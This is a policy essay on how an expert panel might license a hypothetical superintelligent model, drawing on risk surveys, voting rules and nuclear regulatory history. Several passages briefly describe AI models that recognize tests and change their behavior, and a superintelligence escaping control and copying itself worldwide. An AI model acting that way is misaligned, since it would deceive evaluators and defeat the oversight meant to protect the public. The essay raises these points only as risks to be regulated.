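| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel | Not given in its summary | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Experts' estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median chance of a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. In the Delphi study, either a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths could count as catastrophic, so its high percentages are weak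 evidence about the risk of extinction. The July FRONTIER bill sets a lower threshold of harm than any of these.

The estimates also depend on who answers, and people who come to hear about AI risk are not typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, answering a version of one AI Impacts question, gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began. The researchers in the 2023 survey had averaged 16.2 percent.

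AI Impacts argues that this kind of selection doesn't explain the 5 percent median in its survey. It paid respondents and didn't mention risk in the invitation, and the median was the same among those who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the median less useful to a regulator, because some respondents had hardly considered the question. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

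O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities because such numbers obscure how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In their survey, malicious use was the most common worry, at about 11 percent. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about malicious use. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analyzed came from about 4 percent of the people they invited.

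Field found that experts fall roughly into two camps. One regards AI as a controllable tool, and the other regards it as an agent that people may not be able to control. About 35 percent of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a five-point scale of agreement with that statement, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, although there were only about ten safety researchers. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning, so a panel drawn from either camp alone would lack some relevant knowledge.

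Experts' past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mainly people with excellent records in general forecasting, put it at 0.12 percent. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and forecasters with such records did about equally well on 38 questions that events had settled by mid-2025. Accuracy about the next three years also doesn't guarantee accuracy about superintelligence.

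### Questions science cannot yet answer

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, called questions of this sort trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science can't answer. One of his examples is whether a small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, as results at high doses suggest. Testing this directly, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 8 billion mice.

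Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can combine the failure rates of tested parts along every path to disaster they can think of, but they can't prove they have thought of them all. Their estimate may be 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, which nobody can check by experience because 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years before one accident was expected.

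Larch presents both difficulties. To be 95 percent confident that Larch tries to escape in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, the panel needs about 3,000 trials without a single attempt. But the legal limit in the earlier example applied to all of the planned work. If that work consists of 10,000 tasks with independent risks, the risk per task must be below about 1 in 10 million, and the panel needs about 30 million trials without an attempt. Even these would be weak evidence if Larch could recognize a trial, and they would cover only the kinds of failure the testers had thought to look for.

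A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. The difference matters for a panel deciding whether to wait. Researchers may well learn to detect when a model has recognized a test, and a year's delay could then give the panel a much better estimate of Larch's risk. But perhaps the only way to learn how a mind far more capable than any person will behave is to build one. In that case no delay would supply the answer, and society would have to choose between building it without knowing and not building it at all.

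Weinberg wanted scientists to settle everything they could first. He favored adversarial hearings for the remaining questions, like those held before the United States licensed a reactor, where opponents could question the applicant's experts. The final decision on whether to proceed depends on values, so he left it to politics. He thought hearings would force scientists to say where their science ended, which neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation had been willing to do. An AI panel could pay a team to attack the company's safety case and give it full access to the model. Without that access, the hearing would heavily favor the company. Weinberg cites law professor Harold Green's complaint that the public's representatives at reactor hearings usually knew less than the applicant did.

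### Nine estimates, five rules

After its hearing, the panel has to vote. Suppose the nine members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. Field cites an even wider range, with one well-known researcher at 99 percent and another at effectively zero. Suppose too that the law allows a risk of up to 10 percent. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor, but a limit in the middle of the estimates makes the voting rule's effect easier to follow.

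If each member votes on whether the risk is within the limit, Larch is approved by a majority of six to three. The median estimate is 5 percent, which also leads to approval. With an odd number of members, these two rules always give the same result. The arithmetic mean is 19.8 percent, so a panel that averaged its estimates would refuse. A panel that required unanimity would also refuse, because three members' estimates are above the limit.

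The remaining rule averages odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20 percent is odds of 0.25. The panel multiplies its nine odds together and takes the ninth root:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*₉)^(1/9) ≈ 0.062.

Turning this back into a probability, *O*/(1 + *O*), gives 5.8 percent, and the panel approves.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine which rule is right. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that even summarizing when researchers expect AI milestones takes several judgment calls. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one member has the correct picture of AI and nobody knows which. Each member's estimate then gets a ninth of the weight, and the panel's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 19.8 percent. But half of that figure comes from the single member at 90 percent. If the government replaced that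 person with someone at 1 percent, the mean would drop just below 10 percent and the panel would approve. Whoever picks the members, including those with ties to the industry, may therefore decide the outcome before the hearing starts.

Averaging the odds treats new evidence consistently. If a test result is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, every member's odds should triple. The panel's combined odds then triple too, which raises its estimate from 5.8 to about 16 percent and turns the approval into a refusal. The arithmetic mean doesn't follow the evidence in this way. However, averaging odds gives great influence to anyone who is extremely confident. If the most optimistic member said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the original combined estimate would fall from 5.8 to 2.8 percent.

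The median is the hardest to manipulate, because a member who is above or below it can't move it by exaggerating. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried members are. If the member at 90 percent has found a real flaw in Larch's safeguards and the others haven't understood it, the median will hide the best-informed estimate. Discussion before the vote should help, provided the others listen.

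Changing the limit changes which rules approve.

| Limit | Majority or median (5%) | Average of odds (5.8%) | Arithmetic mean (19.8%) | Unanimity (highest estimate 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10% | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20% | Approve | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

With these nine members, all the voting rules give the same result if the limit is below 5 percent. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, only one member would vote to approve. A legislature that chose a strict limit could therefore worry less about the voting rule, but it would have to guard more against someone filling the panel with optimists.

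### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither has enough votes. Suppose the law requires seven votes for any finding. At the 10 percent limit, six members think Larch is safe enough and three don't, so neither side has seven. With these same votes, Larch stays off under licensing, where the company must win a finding that it is safe enough, but starts work under a veto, where the regulator must win a finding that it is too dangerous.

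The burden of proof matters even more if members are as candid as Weinberg hoped. Suppose the four members whose estimates are between 1 and 10 percent decide that the evidence doesn't support any number and abstain. Two members now vote that Larch is safe enough, and three vote that it isn't. If a finding takes five votes, neither side has enough, so the outcome again depends on which side has the burden of proof.

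There is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which chose to create the risk and has the model, the logs and the staff who understand them. But it must be possible to meet that burden. Weinberg observed that no finite experiment can prove something totally harmless, so a law demanding proof that Larch posed no risk would in effect ban it. A very low limit would do the same, though less obviously. If showing that the risk is under 1 in 1,000 takes 30 million trials of a kind nobody can run, no honest panel could find that Larch met the limit, whatever its true risk. Some legislators may want that result, but they should understand when they vote that their choice of limit also decides whether anyone may build such a system.

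### What refusal costs

A panel can also cause deaths by refusing. If Larch would speed up medical research, an extra year's delay means that some patients will die who would otherwise have lived. Those deaths are hard to trace to the panel, while everyone would know who had approved a disaster, so members have a personal reason to be too cautious.

Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would cause 1 million deaths because cures would arrive later. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. Suppose instead that superintelligence would prevent every death, which no one seriously expects in its first year. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would then have to reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill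 a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, the reduction would have to be ten times as large in each case, or 7.5 points in the second.

These figures favor a delay if experts think the danger is around 5 or 10 percent and a year of research could remove much of it. They count only people alive today, and counting later generations too would strengthen the case against risking extinction. But as in the earlier example of a year's wait, the delay achieves nothing if researchers learn nothing from it. When the panel weighs the cures a delay would postpone, it should count only those that need Larch, because medical researchers could keep using the models the panel has already approved.

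Experts may also be more hopeful about AI's benefits than the people they are protecting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in a separate poll. The experts may be right, since they know more about what the technology can do. But a panel that set its own limit on risk would probably accept more danger than the public would, even if it judged every test correctly.

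This is another reason for the legislature to set the limit. The physicists who calculated during the Second World War whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had no legal limit on the risk they could accept. A statute for AI could set one, but a percentage alone would leave the panel too much discretion. The statute would also have to define the catastrophe and the period it covers, fix the rule for combining estimates, and specify what happens if the panel can't reach a finding. Otherwise the members could look at their nine estimates and then pick the rule that gave the verdict they wanted. The panel could still publish its estimate of how many people would die because of a refusal, and legislators who found that number too high could raise the limit in a public vote.

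## What nuclear weapons and nuclear power show

No law limited the risk that the wartime physicists could take with the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's research in Chicago, reportedly decided that work on the atomic bomb should proceed only if the chance of igniting the air was below three in a million. Over the next 80 years, nuclear experts advised governments on several other dangers, and politicians sometimes relied on their advice and sometimes overruled it.

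### Could a bomb ignite the air?

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the worry to early work on the hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an ordinary atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. In 1942, very rough calculations by the physicist Edward Teller suggested that such a bomb might also ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations had removed most of that fear by that summer, when J. Robert Oppenheimer hosted a conference of theorists in Berkeley.

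Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists summarized the argument for air. Very hot air gains energy when its nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy as radiation. The reaction can keep spreading only if the ratio

*S* = energy lost ÷ energy gained

is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists assumed that every collision between two of them would cause a reaction. Even then, *S* fell only to about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In a fireball large enough to matter, the hot electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which would raise *S* further.

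Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, made a simpler argument in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has since put online. Bethe (2020) explained that nuclear reactions around an atomic bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars, and that even in stars they are extremely slow. The sun would need several million years to use up its carbon.

Sources disagree about Compton's limit. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives it as three in a million, citing a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* cites the same interview but reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of nine, and the first is a limit, the *p\** of earlier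 sections, while the second is an estimate of *p*. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in the 1970s, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science.

Bethe's answer fits the calculation better than either number does, because comparing energy gains with losses doesn't produce a probability. If the calculation was right, the air could not ignite, so the remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance that the air would ignite if they had made one, the total risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's reported limit.

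Physicists of the same caliber made a serious error with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They wrongly treated one form of lithium as nearly inert, and the bomb released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The 1946 report, which came after the United States had exploded its first atomic bombs, called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

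Even if the physicists had known *p* exactly, someone would still have had to choose *p\**. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity, which suggests that he took the choice seriously. But the war in Europe ended two months before the first test, which removed the reason he had given for running any such risk. The public knew nothing about the project, most members of Congress had funded it without knowing its purpose, and nobody consulted the neutral countries, whose people faced the same risk. Wartime secrecy explains much of this, but it doesn't make physicists the right people to set the limit.

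### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

The US government decided during the Second World War that it wanted the atomic bomb, but in 1949 it asked its scientists whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". Five civilian commissioners ran the nuclear program through the Atomic Energy Commission, and a committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised them.

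In September 1949, the United States detected the first Soviet atomic explosion. Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, called for "a quantum jump" in the American program. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez went to Washington and warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead on the Super. According to Galison and Bernstein, the commission then went beyond technical questions and asked its advisers what the weapon would cost, what it would be worth militarily, and whether the United States would clearly use it.

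Eight of the nine advisers met from 28 to 30 October. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, given an imaginative and concerted effort. It also found that only an actual test could show whether a design worked, and that the bomb's power would be limited only by the size of what could carry it. Yet no member endorsed a high-priority program, so their advice didn't depend on a belief that the bomb would fail.

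They weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they asked for more fissionable material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield. They also strongly favored work on the "booster", an atomic bomb strengthened by a small amount of fusion fuel.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that the Super "should never be produced". They thought its use would slaughter vast numbers of civilians, that the radioactivity from a few very large bombs might affect the whole world, and that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. They also saw a chance to limit war by example, and argued that if the Soviet Union built and used a Super, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs.

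In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspections. A pledge was therefore less risky than it might seem, since no country could be confident that its bomb worked until it had tested one.

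The five commissioners also disagreed, and in November they sent President Truman both sides of the argument. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) explains that the commission usually took full responsibility for decisions about new weapons but left this one to the president because of its far-reaching consequences. The commissioners still felt their role "should be more than that of experts" on cost and feasibility, so they added their views on diplomacy, military strategy and public opinion.

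| Who | Advice | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Conant, Oppenheimer and four other advisers | Renounce the Super without conditions | Nothing the Soviet Union did |
| Fermi and Rabi | Seek an international pledge not to build it | The Soviet response |
| Commissioners Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Don't build it at this time | For Smyth, the failure of new talks on arms control |
| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Try secret talks with the Soviet Union, then build it if they fail | A successful agreement, or objections from the Defense Department |

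Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, argued that a decision not to build "is more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. His argument applies directly to superintelligence. Smyth admitted that he had no special competence in such questions and doubted that even the wisest people could predict the future, so he wanted an early review. Gordon Dean answered that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. If Dean was right, waiting was harder to reverse than Smyth thought, because the United States might have faced a rival that already had the weapon.

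### How Truman decided

Opponents attacked the committee's moral reasoning as well as its strategy. McMahon asked Truman what moral difference there was between burning 1,000 square miles with one Super and doing so with 143 atomic bombs. On 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

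Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, tried to show that the Super's military value was smaller than it looked. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys

1,000^(2/3) = 100

times the area. DuBridge reckoned that about 30 atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target, and that the materials for one Super could make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two to three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed. This was a useful technical contribution, but it couldn't answer McMahon, who wanted to know why the cheaper way of destroying a city was also the more immoral one.

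The advisers' record weakened their case. Galison and Bernstein note that most of them had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and never explained why the Soviet test had turned them against it. Nine days before the committee finished its report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Fermi and Rabi leaned toward building it on Saturday and opposed it by Sunday. Conant's firmness seems to have changed several minds. This doesn't prove the final advice was wrong, but an expert panel on AI that reversed itself over a weekend would have trouble persuading people that its decision rested on technical knowledge.

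Truman wanted to decide without a public debate. After a senator mentioned the Super on television, the president barred government employees and scientific advisers from speaking publicly about it. He then asked three officials for advice: Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. They met only twice. Late in January 1950, Smyth suggested he might now support the bomb, and Sumner Pike no longer knew what he thought. On 31 January, the three officials recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting.

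President Truman told the public little about his plans for the hydrogen bomb. In the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), available from the Truman Library, he announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic ...", including the hydrogen bomb. In early March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

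A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 percent in favor of building the bomb and 18 percent against. But about half of those polled also wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding. That position was closer to Fermi and Rabi's proposal, and in some respects to Dean and Strauss's, than to what Truman did. A public debate might well have led to the same bomb, but it would probably have forced the president to explain why he wasn't trying for an agreement first.

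The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the advisers' five years, although the design they had considered in 1949 turned out not to work. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. American restraint alone probably wouldn't have prevented that. Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Truman never made an offer like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have answered it.

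The committee should not have had a veto, because its members were answering a question about war, morality and national strategy, on which they had no more authority than other thoughtful citizens. With a veto, a few scientists meeting in secret could have decided how to defend a country whose voters didn't know the question existed. Truman at least had to face those voters. The scientists needed permission to explain in public why they were against the bomb, and time for Congress to hear them before the president decided, but they got neither. In 1954, the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the Super counted against him. Other scientists could see what might happen to them if they gave unwelcome advice.

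### One agency with two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The two duties soon conflicted. In June 1956, the commission's reactor safety advisers reviewed a plan for an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. They wrote to the commission that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission, by then chaired by Strauss, didn't publish their letter and issued a construction permit in August.

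Labor unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor ran again briefly before closing permanently.

In 1957, Congress made the safety advisers a permanent body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The law required the committee to review every application for a power reactor. It also required the commission to publish the committee's reports, including warnings it could previously have withheld. The committee still couldn't stop a license.

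The larger conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it remained. In the early 1970s, scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed, and critics accused it of playing down the scientists' concerns. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

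Japan also divided these duties, but much less effectively. Its main nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check the regulator's work. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

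The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's grounds could cut all its power, but the regulator didn't make the company fix the problem. In the early 1990s, officials had asked power companies to help write the explanation of why plants needn't prepare for a long blackout. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, a process the next section examines.

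Japan's regulators had engineers and legal powers. Kurokawa's commission described officials who knew about the danger but avoided demands that would embarrass the industry or help its opponents in court. An AI regulator could likewise have excellent tests and still fail to act on the results. Separating it from the department that promotes AI would be a sensible start, but all three congressional bills discussed earlier would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business.

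### Can a regulator be too strict?

Many supporters of nuclear power think American regulators made the opposite mistake. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump complained that between 1954 and 1978 the government had authorized 133 reactors that were later completed, but that only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation.

Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and began operating about seven years late. Applying for approval is expensive even if nothing is built. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million labor hours preparing its first design for the NRC's review.

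Regulation is only part of the explanation. The NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle, but construction took about another decade. The builders struggled with an unfinished design and unfamiliar work, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1970s, and high interest rates made every delay costly. But a regulator can raise costs without refusing a license. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC demanded changes at plants that companies had already half built, when changes are especially expensive.

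Too much caution can also kill people. By common estimates, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including accidents. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal, it prevents roughly 200 deaths a year, so a ten-year delay leads to about 2,000 deaths. The figure would be lower if the reactor replaced modern coal plants with good filters, and close to zero if it replaced wind or solar power. Deaths from such delays are hard to trace to a nuclear regulator, and deaths from delaying superintelligence would be just as hard to trace to an AI panel.

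This is the strongest argument from nuclear history against letting experts reject AI systems on safety grounds alone. It applies best to useful models whose worst failures would do limited harm, and much less to a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

### The 2025 order and what followed

Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, less than half the time it had spent on Vogtle. The agency also had to rewrite its rules, reconsider its radiation limits and cut staff in some areas. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as an instruction to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had taken the job of promoting nuclear power away from the safety regulator in 1974, and the president was now restoring much of it.

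Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with four years left in his term. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause. It gave the remaining commissioners a reason to avoid displeasing the White House. A later section discusses whether the law allows such a dismissal.

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the NRC's 553-page proposal of July 2026 as possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order. The rule lets companies support their applications with results from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have tested. A company must still show that its own reactor meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences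 from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes new schedules for hearings in which people challenge a license. The NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in six months. Earlier hearings often took years. The new hearings will also start as soon as the agency admits an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. This saves time, but opponents may have to argue part of their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. Weinberg hoped hearings of this kind would make scientists admit the limits of their knowledge.

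On 12 November, the agency narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress had made permanent after the dispute over the Lake Erie reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's reviews will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman supported the change. There is a good case for it, since experts who spend less time reviewing familiar designs can spend more on unfamiliar ones. How well it works will depend largely on who decides which technologies count as novel.

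The order had directed the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum the law required. The president couldn't abolish the committee by order because Congress had created it. A legislature that wants an AI panel to survive a hostile president should therefore write both the panel's existence and its essential reviews into the statute.

It is too early to know whether the changes have made reactors less safe. The NRC says companies must still meet the same standards to get a license, and Congress had asked for faster reviews in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. So the overhaul is not only a case of a president overriding experts. But if it did reduce safety, people might not notice for years. Suppose it raised the chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year. With 95 reactors, the country would still have about a 62 percent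 chance (0.999⁴⁷⁵) of going five years without one.

### How AI differs from reactors and bombs

The physicists who studied the atmosphere didn't know how readily nitrogen would fuse, but they could assume the worst and still show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. AI researchers know of no law that similarly limits what a superintelligence could do. If they assume the worst about its abilities and aims, they conclude that it could defeat every safeguard. An AI panel will therefore have to rely much more on judgment than Bethe did.

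Engineers also understand how a reactor fails. When fuel loses its cooling water, they can calculate how fast it will heat up and when it will melt. They can misjudge the chance of a tsunami, as they did in Japan, but the reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Some AI models can recognize a test and change their behavior. Companies also already use models to build their successors, whereas a reactor doesn't help design the next one.

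The damage from a reactor accident is usually local. Radioactive material from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe in 1986, but the worst contamination covered parts of three Soviet republics. At Fukushima, the authorities ordered people to leave the area within 20 kilometers of the plant. If a superintelligence escaped human control and could copy itself to computers around the world, there might be no safe place to send people. One country's regulator also couldn't confine the risk to the people who had elected its government.

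Commercial nuclear reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactive material. That is one per 10,000 reactor-years, or 1,000 times the rate of 1 in 10 million that Weinberg mentioned as an engineers' estimate for a catastrophic accident. The comparison is rough, because the estimate wasn't meant for a Soviet design like Chernobyl's, but it suggests that careful estimates of risk can be far too low. Nuclear regulators could discover this only because reactors kept running and most accidents were survivable.

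The hydrogen bomb is closer to superintelligence in the scale of possible harm, but people had less to lose by refusing to build it. Oppenheimer's committee knew of no peaceful use for it, and no company planned to sell it. Superintelligence might cure diseases and would certainly be worth a great deal of money, so a panel that advised against building it would face more opposition, some of it reasonable.

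Reactor engineers could also learn from failures they caused on purpose. In 1954, they destroyed a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert to see what would happen when its power surged. The explosion was stronger than they had predicted, but they had chosen a remote site and kept their distance. AI developers can run similar experiments with weak models on isolated computers. They can't safely do the same with a superintelligence, because the experiment would have to let it try to escape.

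## How expert bodies come to serve the industry they oversee

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear officials knew about the tsunami danger and let the plant's owner put off dealing with it. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it oversees over the public's. Capture seldom requires bribery. An industry can gain influence through election spending, job offers, control of information, an outlook it shares with the regulator, or paying for its own inspections.

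### Money and elections

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is run mainly for its benefit. A government can keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products and keep prices high, and in return an industry can offer politicians votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

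An industry can get the rule it wants even when the public has more at stake. Suppose a weak AI rule is worth $600 million to each of five companies and costs each of 330 million Americans $10 in added risk. The companies gain $3 billion and the public loses $3.3 billion, so the country is $300 million worse off. But each company can justify a large lobbying campaign, while few citizens would spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save $10.

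Stigler's theory doesn't explain why Congress took away the board's control over routes and fares in 1978, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that people allege capture too easily. He says they should show which policy would serve the public, that the actual policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry caused the move. No federal AI regulator with real power exists yet, so the current evidence mostly shows how companies could capture one.

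AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, so the industry's money doesn't all go to the same side. Still, candidates on both sides have learned that an AI company can rescue or ruin a campaign. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in 2028 to far exceed what AI groups spent on the 2026 midterms.

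Legislators can then weaken a regulator by underfunding it, even if they leave its powers unchanged. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing center, at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the FDA's oversight of drugs. Leading the Future alone raised about 12 times CAISI's annual budget. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that bill, left out the funding.

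Kornbluh wants an AI agency with its own source of funds. A levy on developers could provide those funds. If six very large developers each paid $50 million a year, the agency would have 30 times CAISI's present budget. Given the bill's threshold of $10 billion in spending over three years, each company would pay at most 1.5 percent of its average annual spending on AI development. Industry fees already fund most of the FDA's drug work. A drug company owes its fee whatever the FDA decides, and can't take its application to a friendlier reviewer.

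### Jobs before and after government

Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), and now sits on OpenAI's board. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left for Anthropic in 2025. The chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, both worked at OpenAI earlier in their careers.

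AI companies can pay far more than the government. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000, while Kornbluh reports that Anthropic's stock market listing is making hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. Even a government tester without a job offer may worry that a harsh report might hurt their chances of getting one.

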